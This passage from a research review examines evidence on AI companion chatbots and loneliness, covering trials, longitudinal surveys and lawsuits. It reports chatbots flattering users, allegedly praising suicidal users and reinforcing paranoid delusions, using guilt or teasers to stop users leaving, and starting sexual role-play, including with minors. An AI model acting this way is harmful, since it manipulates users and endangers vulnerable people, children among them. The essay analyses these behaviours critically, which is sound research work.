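A smaller trial by Chandra and others, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, did include 60 people who kept to their usual habits. The researchers asked another 89 to use a general chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day. Over five weeks, the chatbot group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. This agrees with the Hungarian survey of celebrity fans, in which the strength of a fan's bond poorly predicted who had problems.

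### Effects on contact with people

Two trials from 2026 bear on the displacement hypothesis, one by giving people an AI and the other by taking it away.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship. About 16% of them dropped out, compared with 10% of those without one.

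People given the affirming chatbot spent as much time with others as people given the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with that time, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. These results give some support to the worry, shared by critics of romance games, that an agreeable partner makes real people seem disappointing.

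This isn't strong support, because the difference is small and comes from comparing two chatbots. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that flattery could do damage. Everyday chat might have less effect. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot made people expect to need slightly more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them. Nobody checked whether later conversations with those people actually went worse.

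In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues reversed the usual design by randomly assigning 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks. That group also met people in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10), but its general well-being didn't improve. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT, such as recipes. But about 42% of the written answers described little or no change in their social lives.

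These results fit displacement, but few participants had replaced a friend with a chatbot, which is what people usually fear from companions. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants had perhaps stopped asking their friends small questions, some of which would have led to conversations.

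The trial has two problems that could exaggerate its effect. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the main trial's final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. People in the two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with less than $6 for the others. The payment may explain why more of them finished the survey, and they may have felt they ought to report some benefit from abstaining.

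Two weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. This result is harder to interpret, because if AI use makes people lonelier, going back to it should have narrowed the gap. The two-week group may have kept some new habits. They reported using AI less than the others, although usage records showed no significant difference. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, so uneven drop-out could also be responsible.

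### Does it matter how human a chatbot seems?

Guingrich and Graziano think the average result of their trial doesn't show an important process. They measured anthropomorphism by asking participants how far they credited Replika with feelings, consciousness and other human qualities. Participants who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more human-like tended to say it had affected their relationships more (0.52), mostly for the better.

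The trial did not randomise how human-like participants found Replika, however, so this is another correlation. Among the word-game players, those who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported bigger effects on their relationships (0.33). Seeing Wordle as human-like is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships, so some people may simply give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about. Seeing Replika as human-like was also unrelated to the separate measure of social health.

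Loneliness at the start was almost uncorrelated with seeing Replika as human-like (0.03). Participants with more signs of vulnerability, such as low self-esteem and mental health problems, didn't report larger effects on their relationships either. Both results are consistent with the prediction that loneliness alone is a poor way to identify users at risk, though neither measures attachment or harm.

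Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence on human-likeness because they varied much of it at random, as the researchers who studied romance games had recommended. A warm model seemed 11 points more conscious to participants than a cold one, on a 100-point scale. It also raised their belief that AI really is conscious by 5 points, although most still thought that it isn't. A more human manner deepens attachment up to a point but doesn't improve people's health, which is consistent with the romance game studies.

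A month with a warm chatbot seems to change people's beliefs about what they are talking to, which complicates the prediction that reminders won't prevent attachment.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested what happens when people believe that a chatbot is human (*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 2026). In two randomised studies, 492 participants did an exercise that gets strangers to feel close quickly, with replies produced in advance by either people or a language model. In emotional conversations, the AI's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers labelled the AI's replies as human.

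Knowing that a partner is an AI can therefore weaken closeness. The prediction about reminders could still hold, because participants could learn this only from the label, whereas Replika users know from the start that Replika is software. The finding suggests that clear labelling matters most at the beginning, or wherever a user might mistake the chatbot for a person.

### People who choose a companion

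Most participants in these trials had not sought out the companion they used. Researchers chose it, told them when to use it and often what to talk about, and paid them. People who download Replika on their own have a reason for doing so, and they can choose the companion's name and personality, talk to it for hours, and quit if it doesn't help. Those still using it after a year are the people it suits or who can't stop, and a three-week trial includes few of either.

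Participants' behaviour after the trials shows how large this gap is. Guingrich and Graziano contacted people four weeks after their trial ended. Of those who answered, 14 of the 65 in the Replika group (22%) had used the chatbot at all since then, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%) who had played again. In the Canadian trial, 14% of the students with a chatbot continued during an extra week, compared with 33% of those with a human partner and 3% of the journal writers.

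Replika was therefore less habit-forming than a crossword for the average participant. This counts against the idea that companions hook almost anyone who tries them, but it reveals little about the people who do get hooked. If researchers paid a random group of adults to play a slot machine for ten minutes a day, most would probably stop when the payments ended, and gambling would still ruin some people. Six members of the Replika group were still using it four weeks later, far too few for the trial to show how they were doing.

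An average can also hide a substantial effect on a few people. If a companion made one user in ten lonelier by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, average loneliness would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, which a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would almost certainly miss. Benefits can be hidden in the same way. A housebound man who chooses a companion because he has nobody to talk to might gain a great deal from it, but a trial of first-year students, who are surrounded by their peers, would not detect that benefit.

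People assigned a chatbot in a trial may also have sought out AI companionship on their own. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. But the trial limited them to short conversations with a model they hadn't picked. Zhao and colleagues studied people who had chosen their AI, but accepted only those willing to give it up for $40 a week, an offer that anyone deeply attached to a companion would probably have refused.

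The trials are a better guide to what happens when a company makes a general assistant warmer for everyone, including people who never wanted a companion. This may already be happening. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model set to a λ of 0.28, which is below the 0.5 at which people became most attached.

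## Studies that follow existing users

Few people in the randomised trials had chosen the companion they talked to. Researchers can learn about people who did choose one by following existing users for months to see how their lives change. But without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether the companion changed its users or whether people whose lives were already changing turned to it more.

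### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured engagement by interaction intensity, use for companionship, and willingness to share personal matters. Interaction intensity combined time spent chatting with how far the chatbots had become part of users' lives, including whether users would be sorry to lose them.

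The well-being score averaged answers about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. In the second survey only, participants estimated how long they spent with other people in person on an average day, from less than ten minutes to more than three hours.

Users' habits mostly persisted over the year, though 108 of the 439 stopped using the chatbots. People who used them intensively at the start were more likely to continue, while those who had come mainly for companionship were neither more nor less likely to. Intensive users also tended to use the chatbots more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they had done so at first, so companionship can grow out of use that began as entertainment.

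Users who were more engaged at the second survey had slightly lower well-being than their earlier scores would predict. The coefficient for interaction intensity was −0.08, so someone one standard deviation above average in intensity scored 0.08 standard deviations lower in well-being.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reduced contact with people could explain this. Someone one standard deviation higher in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with others went with 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the link that runs through in-person contact:

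−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is tiny. On the seven-point well-being scale it comes to roughly 0.03 of a point, which nobody would notice in their own life.

According to the paper's summary, lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between engagement and well-being, but the results don't support this. Contact accounts for only about −0.02 of the total association of −0.08. Although the remaining −0.06 was no longer statistically significant, it was more than twice as large as the part contact explained.

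Even the small indirect effect may not mean that chatbot use displaced in-person contact. Participants reported both in the same survey, and the survey a year earlier had not measured in-person contact. Someone who lost a job between the surveys would have fewer colleagues to talk to, feel worse and have more time for Character.AI. The well-being score also includes loneliness, support and belonging, so it was bound to be somewhat related to time with other people.

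Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later (−0.03 for intensity) once the researchers accounted for engagement at that later point. This counts against the idea that past use does lasting damage. We would expect this result if chatbots lowered well-being only while people were using them, or if unhappy people were using them more at the time.

The follow-up kept only 37% of the original sample. Much of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site where the researchers had recruited them. But people who had used the chatbots intensively were less likely to return, as were happier people. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, though no adjustment can show what happened to the heavy users who didn't return. Because happier people dropped out more often, the fall in average life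 satisfaction between the surveys, from 4.99 to 4.41, isn't good evidence that users became less satisfied.

### Does loneliness come before chatbot use or after it?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times in a year, which made them better able to study the order of events. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people were probably not using a companion in any strong sense.

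People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased this use tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Loneliness might therefore lead people to use chatbots more, which might in turn make them lonelier.

Only the first half of this pattern held when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says social connection is harder to shift because it is a more stable part of how people see themselves. That is reasonable, but the result for isolation rests on a single question, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The study also doesn't test displacement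 directly, because it measured how isolated people felt rather than whether they saw fewer people.

The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer, because it appeared with both measures. It also differs from the research on media figures, in which loneliness barely predicted attachment. This may well be because chatbots can reply. However, predicting that lonely people will use chatbots more on average is much easier than predicting which of them will become dependent, and Folk and Dunn didn't measure dependence.

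Their data on life events fit compensation less well. Hedrih notes that people tended to feel less connected after a break-up but did not make more social use of chatbots. If unmet romantic need drives people to companion AI, we might have expected such use to rise. But probably few participants used a chatbot as a romantic partner, so a rise among those who did could easily have been lost in the average.

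A hidden cause could also produce the whole pattern. Someone sliding into depression might start confiding in ChatGPT in March and stop answering friends' messages in July. The chatbot use would come first but would not have caused the withdrawal. Asking participants about break-ups and house moves helps to rule out some hidden causes, but not a gradual decline in mental health.

### Replika users on Reddit

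*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares what people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a forum about Replika. The 1,984 Replika users had all written phrases such as "my Replika". The three comparison groups were people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people in forums about films and cute animals. The researchers matched the groups on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. This makes the study a quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups as a trial does but doesn't assign people to them at random.

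Software identified posts that expressed loneliness or suicidal thoughts. After Replika users started posting about Replika, they expressed loneliness an estimated 63% to 106% more than the comparison groups, and suicidal thoughts an estimated 28% to 52% more. Such posts were rare, so the absolute differences were small. A second analysis, which compared changes over time, estimated that the share of posts expressing loneliness rose about half a percentage point more among Replika users.

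The large percentages for loneliness also come mostly from changes in the comparison groups. On the study's measure of change, lonely language barely rose among Replika users (+0.03), while it fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). The finding is therefore mainly that Replika users didn't improve when others did, rather than that they became lonelier. Suicidal language, however, rose among Replika users (+0.12) and fell in the other groups.

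Replika may have kept people lonely who would otherwise have recovered. The matching could also explain the result. To resemble Replika users, some people in the comparison groups must have been writing unusually lonely posts in the first year. If many of them were just having a bad year, they would have improved anyway, whereas people who seek out an AI companion may have been lonely for a long time.

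The starting date is also a problem because it marks a person's first post about Replika, which could come months after they first used it. Their posts after that date would include those in Replika forums, where loneliness is a common topic. Some people may also have joined the forums because they were upset about the removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. The study is reasonable evidence that people who post about Replika are a vulnerable group, but weak evidence that Replika made them vulnerable.

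### Benefits and withdrawal in the same user

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American adults who used companion apps. Most described benefits. One had run out of things to say to a friend and rehearsed the conversation with a character who resembled her, which helped him organize his thoughts. Another said talking to a chatbot had made him more confident. Several valued being able to say anything at any hour without being judged.

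The clearest account of withdrawal came from a woman who also believed she had changed for the better after Replika helped her realise that she rushed into decisions. But she no longer saw the need for friends, saying, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." When she tried to put people first, she ended up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. Another participant's companion advised him to seek out more people, but he had nobody to turn to.

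These accounts show that displacement can feel real to a user, and that benefit and harm can occur together. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that found a similar combination. The interviews can't show how common this combination is, and the woman might have withdrawn from her friends even without Replika. Similarly, somebody who says that a chatbot gave him confidence can't know how he would have felt without it.

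Some reported benefits are too important to dismiss for that reason. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what they would have done without it, and people may credit an app with a recovery that had several causes. But if even a few of them are right, the app helped save lives, which matters far more than a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in average well-being and would hardly show up in a six-question well-being score.

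### Which users are better or worse off?

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, looked for distinct types of user among 467 British and American adults who talked to an AI for social purposes. About three quarters named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The questions covered users' practical motives, how enriching and well coordinated the exchanges felt, whether the AI seemed able to feel, and how much they thought of it as part of themselves.

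The method produced five groups. Sahandi and Banks then compared the groups on loneliness and "relatedness", the sense of closeness and care people got from the relationship. They measured both on seven-point scales.

| Group | Share of users | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
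| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |

The users with the closest bonds were the least lonely, contrary to what many critics would expect. But group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and the closest group, of about 30 people, was significantly less lonely than only two of the other four. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in relatedness, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The relatedness questions asked how interacting with the AI affected people's sense of closeness, so someone devoted to a companion would almost certainly score high.

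Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether a close bond relieved loneliness or whether people who get on well with others also bond more easily with an AI. The second explanation would fit the older finding that attachment to media figures extends ordinary social life. Even the group with the closest bonds averaged 3.94 out of 7, just below the midpoint, on whether the AI could feel. A strong bond doesn't seem to require a firm belief that the companion has feelings, which fits the prediction that reminders won't prevent attachment.

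Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of Character.AI users in which those with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions reported lower well-being. This need not contradict Sahandi and Banks. Someone with plenty of friends may feel very close to a chatbot and be content, while someone with nobody else to confide in may depend on one without feeling especially close to it. Measuring only how attached people are, or only how long they chat, would not distinguish these two cases.

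Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants' views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the generic chatbot, and by the third week the two had begun to converge. Some apparent effects of a product may therefore come from how a user habitually relates to chatbots. The study tracked how bonds developed rather than how well-being changed, so it can't show who benefits.

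Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. But according to the Association for Psychological Science, it remains unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. This gap matters because these people have the most to gain from some company and perhaps also the most to lose if chatbots replace the little human contact they have.

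### Heavy use as a sign of distress

Unhappiness could lead to heavy use rather than result from it, just as frequent headaches lead people to take more painkillers. This may also explain why people who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

The studies give this view considerable support. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, isolation predicted later chatbot use however they measured it. In the Character.AI study, well-being at the start predicted well-being a year later far better (0.75) than current chatbot use did (−0.08). In Sahandi and Banks's survey, hours of use had no significant link with loneliness once the type of relationship was taken into account. Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues mostly used AI for productivity. Giving it up reduced loneliness no more among heavy daily users than among lighter ones, but the reduction was greater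 among people who had used ChatGPT for longer.

However, use that begins as a response to distress can make that distress worse. Some people drink because they are miserable, and the drinking makes them more so. Folk and Dunn's result for emotional isolation is what we would expect if chatbots had a similar effect. The symptom view explains why heavy users tend to be unhappy, but it doesn't rule out that some of them would be better off using a companion less.

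If heavy use is only a symptom, a daily time limit would take away a comfort without addressing the underlying problem. A company could still treat a sudden increase in late-night conversations as a reason to ask how the user is doing. If heavy use also causes harm, a limit might help, though a user with no one else to talk to would need more than that.

### Separating displacement from compensation

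Compensation currently has better support than displacement as an explanation of why people turn to chatbots. Loneliness came before increased use, and interviewees often said they had started because they lacked company. There is much less evidence that companions then make up for that lack. The evidence for displacement is suggestive but thin, mainly a small correlation from a single survey and a few users' accounts. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT supports displacement more directly, though not for companion use.

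Better surveys could help distinguish displacement from compensation, but researchers would need to ask about companion use, in-person contact and loneliness at least three times, preferably starting before people first tried a companion. They should compare each person with their own usual level rather than with other people. If a student normally sees friends four evenings a week, displacement predicts that she will see them less often after her companion use rises. Compensation predicts that her companion use will rise after she starts seeing friends less often, perhaps because her closest friend moved away. Both could happen to the same student at different times, so two surveys a year apart aren't enough.

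A randomised trial with people who already use companions would be more convincing, because it could rule out hidden causes such as depression. Researchers could ask a random half of the participants to cut their use substantially. If companions displace time with people, those who cut down should spend more time with others. If companions compensate for missing company, those who cut down should become lonelier without seeing other people more. If heavy use is merely a symptom of another problem, neither their loneliness nor their social lives should change much.

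A second experiment could test whether people use companions to compensate for a lack of human company. Researchers could offer randomly chosen users more company, such as a weekly meal with the same small group, without restricting their companion use. If compensation explains the use, those who enjoy the meals should start using their companions less. If use stays the same, either the companion provides something the group doesn't or the habit no longer depends on the need that started it.

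The trial would have to last for months, because people who suddenly lose a companion often mourn it. Their loneliness might rise in the first weeks even if they would be better off later. Researchers running a short trial could mistake that grief for proof that the companion had been meeting a need. Having users cut down gradually would reduce this problem, and would probably persuade more of the deeply attached users to take part.

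## Harms that depend on the companion answering back

Fans of fictional characters grieve, feel ashamed and sometimes overspend, so research on them helps predict those harms in companion AI. It helps much less with harms caused by something the companion does. Every reader of a novel gets the same bleak passage about death, but a companion replies to what one person has just written, and its reply can make things worse.

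### Replies to people in crisis

Some users tell a companion that they want to die. Unlike a television character, the companion composes a reply to fit the conversation so far. It may go along with the user if its training rewarded agreeable answers or if the conversation has turned into a role-play.

De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to messages about depression, anxiety and self-harm. Audits test the replies directly, so they don't depend on a tragedy being reported. But they can't show how a reply affects a real person, which is the question in the court cases.

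In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also held that the app is a product where the claims concern its defects rather than the ideas it expresses. Her examples of alleged defects were the lack of age checks and reporting tools, so it remains unclear whether a harmful reply would count as a defect or an idea.

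The case settled before reaching that question. Garcia's suit and three other families' suits against the company ended in October 2026, with dismissals that bar the families from bringing the same claims again. As of 25 October, Moen had found no court ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid, which would take companions away from millions of people. The court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

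Kentucky's attorney general has also sued the company, alleging that in 2025 its chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried and failed to get similar replies after the company had added safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, but a journalist's test could easily miss a rare failure.

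Most of the newer cases concern ChatGPT, which only some people use as a companion. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They argue that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

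In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion for consolidation discussed eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, indicated to ChatGPT early one morning that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reproduces the alleged reply, an affectionate farewell that praised him.

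In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Only the full conversations could show who introduced the words or what the replies encouraged. The families' cases were still pending on 1 December.

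Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more American states sued on 14 October. The eight states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they could win without proving that a particular reply caused a particular death.

These cases are better evidence than most accounts of a suicide because chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, so nobody has to remember it. But lawyers choose which passages to put in a complaint, and nobody can tell from a log what would have happened otherwise. ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide whatever it wrote, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. A company can still judge a chatbot's replies without knowing whether they caused a death. If a crisis-line volunteer praised a caller's decision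 to die, the charity would act even if the caller survived.

### Agreement that reinforces a belief

When someone becomes convinced that the neighbours are spying on them, friends and relatives will usually express some doubt. If a companion agrees instead, the user gets what looks like a second opinion. The user and the companion can then build on each other's messages until a vague suspicion has become a detailed story. Companions may agree because companies train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right.

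People can have delusions about media figures without getting any reply. A person with erotomania may believe for years that a film star loves them, though the star never writes back. A companion AI does reply, so it could tell a user that such a belief is true.

The most serious allegation of this kind concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that her heirs allege ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit about a man who killed his mother and himself, allowing it to run alongside related state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so the ruling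 doesn't establish whether the allegation is true.

There is better evidence that agreement affects people in milder ways. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, an affirming chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their human contacts than a neutral one did. But that trial didn't study delusions, and it would be unethical to assign people with paranoia to a chatbot that agrees with them. Evidence about delusions therefore comes mostly from individual cases, where it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. For example, a man who is becoming psychotic may talk to ChatGPT all night because everyone else has stopped listening, but those conversations could still make him worse.

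### Making it harder to say goodbye

A companion AI can often detect that a user is about to leave, because some users announce it. A character in a novel can beg someone to stay, but can't detect when the reader is about to close the book. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in about 12% of conversations with two AI companions and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In long conversations the share could exceed half.

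The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user and say goodbye after exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion. They judged 200 replies from each app, counting a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty about leaving or hinted at something worth staying for. PolyBuzz sent such replies in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness companion, sent none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

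De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. Their audit shows that the messages are common, but not that anyone designed them to keep users online. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a clingy reply may have been part of the character's role. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, found that 18% of the popular Character.AI bots they examined had descriptions involving unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession. Role-play is a less convincing explanation for Replika's messages, because Replika gives each user a single companion presented as caring.

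The researchers tested whether the messages work by asking 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each person then received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
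| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that it hadn't had an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The hint produced about 16 times as many messages as the friendly goodbye, slightly more than the 14 times given in the paper. Curiosity helped to explain the hint's effect, since participants had to write back to learn what Jessie wanted to tell them. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five replies, but enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written back. In 75% of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, so many seem to have been trying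 to leave politely.

An extra minute with a chatbot does little harm, though it might matter more at one in the morning, or to someone who has loved the companion for a year. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. Pleas to stay could drive away casual users while holding those already attached, but we can't know from this experiment, because its participants were strangers to the companion.

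### The hyper attachment argument

De Freitas has since argued that a companion may attract stronger attachment than other objects of affection. He finds that users of AI companions show the four usual signs of attachment: closeness, distress at separation, comfort and security. He also points out that companions combine features rarely found together, because they reply and seem to empathise, as people do, but are available at any hour and don't seem to judge. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects", an idea similar to the supernormal stimuli proposed for fictional characters.

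The evidence for the first three signs is reasonably good. In one survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Users also mourn companions they have lost, and talking to a companion gives them some relief from loneliness. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth sign, security, is the most tentative.

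It is conjecture that companions attract stronger attachment than people do. De Freitas supports the idea with a table of features, but the classification is his own and leaves out fictional characters. The survey results don't support it as a general claim, since family members still ranked first for Replika users, who also expected to mourn a pet more than their companion. Replika may also rank high among people who have few close friends, in which case its rank reflects their lack of friends as much as the companion's appeal. A better test would vary a single feature, such as whether the companion is available at night, and measure how attached people become.

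People are motivated to look after someone who seems distressed, and an AI companion can claim to be lonely or afraid. A user who leaves it then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need help. De Freitas suggests that users may come to give the AI some of the care they would otherwise have given to people. He thinks teenagers, and old people who have lost relatives or pets, may be especially vulnerable.

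People can feel protective towards an AI. Many of Neuro-sama's fans described it as a daughter in need of care. But the farewell experiment gives the theory little support, because the plea of need had the smallest effect of the five and guilt had no detectable role. De Freitas predicts that such pleas will work better on people who are more attached, which could explain the weak result among strangers. He also predicts that feeling responsible for the AI will help explain why some users see less of other people, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it. Neither prediction has been tested. If he is right, a company could remove its companion's displays of distress without making it less comforting.

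### Interactive fiction, compulsive use and sexual content

Many people who talk to a romantic chatbot may want a story more than a partner. Kieserman and colleagues collected the descriptions of 5.8 million Character.AI bots and analysed 2,468 of them closely, along with 2,078 Reddit posts. Of the popular bots, 63% set up a romantic or sexual relationship with the user. But the descriptions often read like the opening of a novel, with a mafia boss, a school bully or a kidnapping, and 39% of the popular bots used characters from existing fiction.

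Some Reddit users treated the bot as a co-author. They said it got them past writer's block, helped them finish fan fiction and surprised them with ideas they wouldn't have had. Research on fiction and its fans should apply better to these users than to people who regard a bot as their husband.

Others described something closer to emotional dependence. One had skipped classes to use Character.AI, and another spent nearly all day on it and had lost interest in everything else. Several posted screenshots showing 19 hours or more of use in a day. One had averaged almost seven hours a day hoping to cure loneliness and felt lonelier as a result. A few defended heavy use as an escape from a hard life or a substitute for more harmful addictions.

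We can't estimate from this study how common either kind of use is, because the researchers sought out 830 posts about addiction. A person may also move from one kind to the other. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, those who used the bots intensively tended to rely on them more for companionship later.

Users also complained that bots turned sexual unprompted, even in role-plays about parents and children, and one user was distressed by a description of sexual coercion. Complaints that the filters were too strict were far more common. Adults will disagree about how much explicit role-play an app should allow, but that is a separate question from sexual role-play with a child. Unlike a book, a bot can start a sexual scene in response to a child's compliment and adapt it to the child's answers.

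Many teenagers could have encountered such replies. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. Character.AI allowed teenagers until it announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025. About a fifth of the popular bots in the study by Kieserman and colleagues were set in schools. Of the 23% that gave a character's age, about a fifth included a character aged 13 to 17. Some descriptions suggested intimacy between a minor and an adult. The researchers reported one bot described as a paedophile, but it was still on the site several months later.

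These figures describe what people wrote when they created the bots, not what happened in conversations, and the researchers didn't know the posters' ages. Families suing the company alleged that its bots had exposed minors to sexual content, but they settled before a court could rule on the claim. So it is unclear how often such conversations took place or how they affected the children. Companies should prevent them anyway, since children would lose no benefit.

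### What users confide

A user who tells a companion a secret is typing it into a company's product, whereas a fan who confesses to a poster reveals it to no one. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people revealed more to software that seemed human, so the qualities that make a companion pleasant to talk to may also make its users less guarded.

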